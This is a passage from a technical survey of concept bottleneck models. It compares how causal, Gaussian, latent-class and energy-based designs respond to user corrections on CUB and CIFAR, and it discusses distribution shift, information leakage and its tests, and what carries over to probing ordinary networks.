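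Dominici and colleagues do not require the model's graph to match the world. A model could predict heart attacks from smoking and smoking from lung cancer, even though smoking causes lung cancer. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, do want the two to match. They fit a graph to data, which leaves some arrows without a direction, and have a language model with access to background documents orient or delete these arrows. Each concept with parents is then a weighted sum of them,

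Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ(x) Vⱼ,

with weights θᵢⱼ that the network computes from the input. De Felice and colleagues prove that, because the weights can vary in this way, the model can approximate any function whatever its graph. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the graph is correct, much as a high IIA means little when the alignment map is unrestricted.

### How many corrections each design needs

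The usual benchmark is CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. Park simulated a user who always corrects the concept whose probability is closest to .5. The last column averages accuracy over every number of corrections, from none to all:

| Model | No corrections | Five corrections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, separate concepts | 67.3% | 76.8% | 96.0% |
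| Energy-based | 69.7% | – | 86.3% |
| Gaussian, covariance for each input | 69.9% | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Latent classes | 72.4% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

Of the three models with a reported figure after five corrections, only the latent-class model was above 90%. In the tests by Vandenhirtz and colleagues, the autoregressive model started at 69.2%. It responded to corrections better than the standard model but caught up with the Gaussian model only after many corrections.

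The choice of concepts to correct also matters. With five corrections in random order, the Gaussian model reached only 76.1%, about the same as the standard model with well-chosen corrections. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a selection policy that halved the error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 in random order.

CUB is an unusually favorable test for joint models. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) explains that all photographs of a species share the same concept labels. The 200 species therefore have at most 200 combinations of the 112 concepts, and knowing a few of a bird's labels nearly identifies its species. Park's model could have up to 200 latent classes, and its training started from groups of images with similar concept labels.

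The latent-class model also did better on two sets of small images of everyday things, averaging 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 51.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.9% and 45.2% for the standard model. Part of its lead on CIFAR-10 came from an extra loss that trains the label predictor on the true concepts. Adding the same loss to the standard model reduced the gap from 2.6 to 1.6 points.

Not every joint model responds well to corrections. The energy-based model had a lower average than the standard CBM on all three datasets. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a similar result for an artificial decision-support task. Correcting at most one concept per example raised a standard CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2% but lowered the energy-based model's from 86.9% to 83.4%. The energy-based model also compares the input directly with the label, so the input may outweigh a corrected concept. This could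 explain a weak response to corrections, but not a drop in accuracy.

A joint model can also spread a user's mistakes. When one in five corrections on CUB was wrong, the latent-class model averaged 82.3% if it treated them all as correct, slightly below the standard model's 83.0%. Accounting for the error rate raised its average to 93.7%, because the model could then check each correction against the others.

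### When the correlations change

The training and test images in CUB and CIFAR come from the same sources, so these results do not show what happens when the correlations between concepts change. In the collection of science and fantasy texts, for example, suppose that topic and sentiment agree in 90% of the texts a joint model learns from, but in only 10% of the new texts. After someone corrects the topic to "science", the model gives positive sentiment a probability of .9, although only 10% of the new science texts are positive. A model that ignores the correlation would keep that probability at .5.

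Predicting concepts separately does not fully prevent reliance on spurious correlations, because a sentiment predictor trained on the original texts may have learned to detect the topic. De Felice and colleagues argue that both the Gaussian model and Dominici and colleagues' graphs capture only associations and are vulnerable to spurious correlations. They report that their own model relies on such correlations less. This improvement depends on having a graph that remains correct for the new data.

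The original CBM experiments tested a different kind of shift, in which the backgrounds of the bird photographs changed. The bottleneck models made substantially fewer errors than a standard network. This suggests that a bottleneck can reduce reliance on the background, but not that learned correlations among the concepts remain valid.

### Leakage

A bottleneck works as intended only if the concept scores carry no information about the label beyond the concepts themselves. Havasi and colleagues give the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and tails. A concept predictor might score cats .92 for fur and .90 for a tail, and score dogs the reverse. Both concepts are correctly marked as present for every animal, but a label predictor that receives the scores can tell cats from dogs by comparing them, a problem called leakage. Correcting the fur score to exactly 1 erases this signal,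 so even a true correction can make the label prediction worse.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the label as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

where Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of a concept, Cᵢ its true value, Y the label and I the mutual information. A representation can also leak information about another concept beyond what the true labels provide. Researchers have several practical tests for leakage:

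- *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes the concepts least correlated with the label and trains two classifiers to predict the label from them, one using the true values and one using the model's scores. If the scores give better predictions, they carry extra information.
- Park shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The concept labels then contain no information about the images, so accuracy above chance indicates leakage.
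- Park also replaces all the predicted concepts with their true values. If accuracy falls, the label predictor probably relied on something other than the concepts.

With shuffled concept labels on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, the standard and latent-class models scored 1.0% and a Gaussian model 5.0%. These models pass only zeros and ones to the label predictor. A label-free CBM scored 65.3%, about as high as with the correct concept labels. It passes on continuous scores based on CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. On CIFAR-10, 50 true corrections lowered this model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%. Modelling dependencies therefore need not cause much leakage, but passing on continuous scores can.

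### What carries over to ordinary networks

Giving the label predictor only zeros and ones lowers accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. When Marcou and colleagues kept only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts, the standard and Gaussian models identified 48–49% of the birds. Adding 20 unlabelled variables, modelled jointly with the concepts, raised accuracy to 68.2%. Correcting a concept also updates these variables.

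However, when they used 500 unlabelled variables and trained the model without a loss for corrections, correcting the concepts barely changed its accuracy, even though it still predicted the concepts about as well as before. Training the model to give the right label after a correction made it respond to corrections again. An ordinary network has neither a bottleneck nor this kind of training, so when a researcher edits a direction, other parts of the activations can still pass on the same information, and an accurate probe would not reveal this.

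A predictor that reads a concept from a representation isn't enough to set that concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the predictor estimates the probability of a concept given the representation, while setting the concept requires the distribution of representations given the concept. Concept bottleneck models usually avoid this problem by giving each concept a single number whose sigmoid is the concept's probability. In an ordinary network, many different activations produce the same probe score, and the score doesn't determine which one to use.

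*Measuring What Matters* describes a related failure in a concept bottleneck model (CBM) that replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Because training only matched these vectors to the concept detector, they became nearly identical, and accuracy stayed at 87.5% after one concept was corrected.

Joint prediction itself is easier to transfer, since a researcher can train a joint predictor on a frozen network's activations. Park did this by training a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder, using the CIFAR-10 concepts. After 20 corrections, the joint model predicted the remaining concepts with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.945 for separate prediction, so it had learned useful dependencies among the concepts. But it learned them from concept labels that also came from CLIP, so the result does not show that the image encoder uses these dependencies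 in its own computation.
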